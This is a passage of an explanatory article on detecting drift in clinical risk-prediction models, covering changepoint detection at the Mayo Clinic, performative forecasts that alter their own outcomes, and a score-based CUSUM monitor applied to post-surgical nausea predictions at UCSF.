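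The researchers applied it to 298,039 records from mid-May to mid-June 2020 and found one changepoint, in early June, when many variables suddenly dropped to almost zero. The drop was caused by a fault in the data system, not by the pandemic. The system had stopped sending information about patients' earlier use of the hospital to the model. The software raised no error because a new patient can have no history. The clinic's staff noticed the problem only several days later.

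Murph and colleagues write that their method would have detected the fault on the first day. That is plausible for such a large change, but they ran the analysis afterwards, on data that included the days after the fault. A much simpler check for variables that suddenly fall to zero would probably have detected it too. The method also treats records as independent, which makes false changepoints more likely because there were about 37 records per patient.

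The method placed changepoints on 13 and 14 February 2020, mainly because troponin test results were missing more often. Doctors order this test when they suspect a serious heart problem, so whether a patient has a result is informative. Nobody has found out why the results went missing. The researchers expect that the missing results affected the forecasts, but they did not score the forecasts before and after either change, so the size of the effect is unknown.

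### When a forecast changes the outcome

If a doctor acts on a correct warning and prevents the event, the warning looks like a false alarm in the record. Researchers call forecasts that influence their own outcomes performative.

Suppose some patients have a 40% risk of a complication without treatment and a 10% risk with it, and doctors treat everyone whose forecast is at least 20%. If a model correctly forecasts the untreated risk of 40%, doctors will treat these patients, only 10% will have complications, and the model's expected Brier score will be 0.18. A second model that forecasts 10% for the same patients, but whose forecasts doctors don't use, will score 0.09. But if the hospital switched to the second model, doctors would stop treating these patients, 40% would have complications, and that model's expected score would be 0.33. Comparing two models' scores on the same cases is therefore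 unfair if only one of them influences treatment.

The Brier score is not proper in this situation. A forecaster who knew how the doctors behaved would get the best expected score, 0.10, by reporting exactly 20%, which is just high enough to trigger treatment but matches neither the untreated risk nor the treated one. Retraining is risky for a similar reason. A new model fitted to these outcomes without information about treatment would predict a risk of only 10% for such patients, and doctors who trusted it would stop treating them.

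The strength of this effect can change over time. In studies, TREWS, an early-warning system for sepsis, reduced deaths in hospital by making doctors more likely to give high-risk patients antibiotics. Doctors' willingness to use the system depended on their earlier experience with it. If doctors come to trust such a system more, the event rate among patients with high forecasts falls, and a monitor may report a changepoint even though neither the model nor the patients' underlying risks have changed.

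### Monitoring untreated patients

One way to avoid this problem is to score only the patients whom doctors did not treat. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) examines when this works. The untreated patients can be unrepresentative, because doctors tend to leave low-risk patients untreated. Suppose half of all patients have a 5% risk and half a 40% risk, and the model predicts both risks correctly. If doctors treat nobody, the average Brier score is 0.144. If they start to treat 90% of the high-risk group, the average among untreated patients falls to 0.065, although the model is no better.

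Feng and colleagues therefore compare patients with the same forecast. Among untreated patients with a forecast of 40%, 40% should still have the event, however few of these patients remain. They prove that a monitor can treat this comparison as if forecasts had no effect on outcomes, provided that either of two conditions holds:

- Among patients with the same forecast, doctors' decisions to treat are unrelated to what would happen without treatment. This is true, for example, if doctors decide from the forecast alone. If they also use other recorded information, such as age, the monitor has to compare patients who match on that too.
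- Doctors use information that the monitor lacks, but this biases the comparison by a constant amount. Suppose they recognize and treat the sickest patients with a forecast of 40%, so that only 30% of the untreated ones have the event. If the true risk rises to 50% and the untreated rate rises to 40%, the monitor sees the correct change of 10 points, although both rates are too low.

Under the second condition, an operator can detect that calibration has changed but can't determine whether the model was calibrated initially. The same approach can help when outcomes are missing for other reasons, such as when doctors order a diagnostic test mainly for patients with high forecasts.

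Feng and colleagues call their monitor a "score-based CUSUM", but "score" here does not mean a scoring rule. In statistics, it is also the name for the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to a parameter. If the parameter is a shift in the log-odds of every forecast, the slope for one case, when the shift is zero, is

y − p,

which is simply the forecast error. (It is also the rate at which the log score would improve if the forecast were slightly higher.) These slopes average zero while the model is calibrated. In the running example, they average 0.2 after the change. If the model was miscalibrated from the start, the monitor uses a corrected forecast for p, based on earlier patients.

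For each possible changepoint, the monitor adds up the slopes from that point to the present, and it raises an alarm if the largest total, positive or negative, exceeds a threshold. A second parameter can weight each error by the forecast, so that errors in opposite directions at high and low forecasts don't cancel. The thresholds come from simulating outcomes for the same sequence of forecasts, so they allow for changes over time in the mix of untreated patients.

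In simulations where risks changed most among high-risk patients, more trust in the model slowed detection because fewer of those patients went untreated. Another monitor corrected the average Brier score by giving more weight to untreated patients who had been likely to receive treatment. Even with the exact treatment probabilities, it never detected the change when trust was high, because it depended on a few patients with very large weights. A hospital could avoid relying on untreated patients by withholding forecasts from a small random group, but this would be hard to justify if the warnings save lives.

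### Nausea after surgery

Feng and colleagues applied their monitor to records of 2,434 surgical patients from the University of California, San Francisco. They trained a model on patients from January 2018 to May 2019 to predict nausea and vomiting after surgery. Doctors can prevent these with drugs, so they counted patients who received at least two of certain drugs as treated and monitored the model only on the others. They assumed the first of the two conditions and used 200 patients to establish the model's initial calibration. They began monitoring in mid-December 2019 and limited the probability of a false alarm to 20%.

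The alarm came in late 2020, and a Bayesian monitor raised one at about the same time. The researchers suggest three possible causes. The anesthesia department had changed how it gave the preventive drugs, the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, and infection with the virus may have affected patients' health. The data don't show which was responsible. The change in how the drugs were given would also make the alarm harder to interpret, because patients who received only one of the drugs counted as untreated. If doctors began to give one drug more often, nausea would become rarer among "untreated" patients even if their underlying risk stayed the same.

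In a second analysis, the researchers retrained the model after every ten patients and started monitoring in October 2020. Neither monitor raised an alarm, and the model's AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.59. The retrained model apparently stayed calibrated, but it was still not much better than chance at ranking patients by risk.

The researchers did all this with past records, as Murph and colleagues did at the Mayo Clinic. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (2025) is also a retrospective study, of a model that the US Veterans Health Administration uses nationwide. It found relatively minor drift between 2016 and 2019, and recommends regular audits of such models and real-time alerts for their users. Retrospective studies can show that a monitor would have raised an alarm, but not whether busy staff would have investigated it or found the cause in time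 to help patients.
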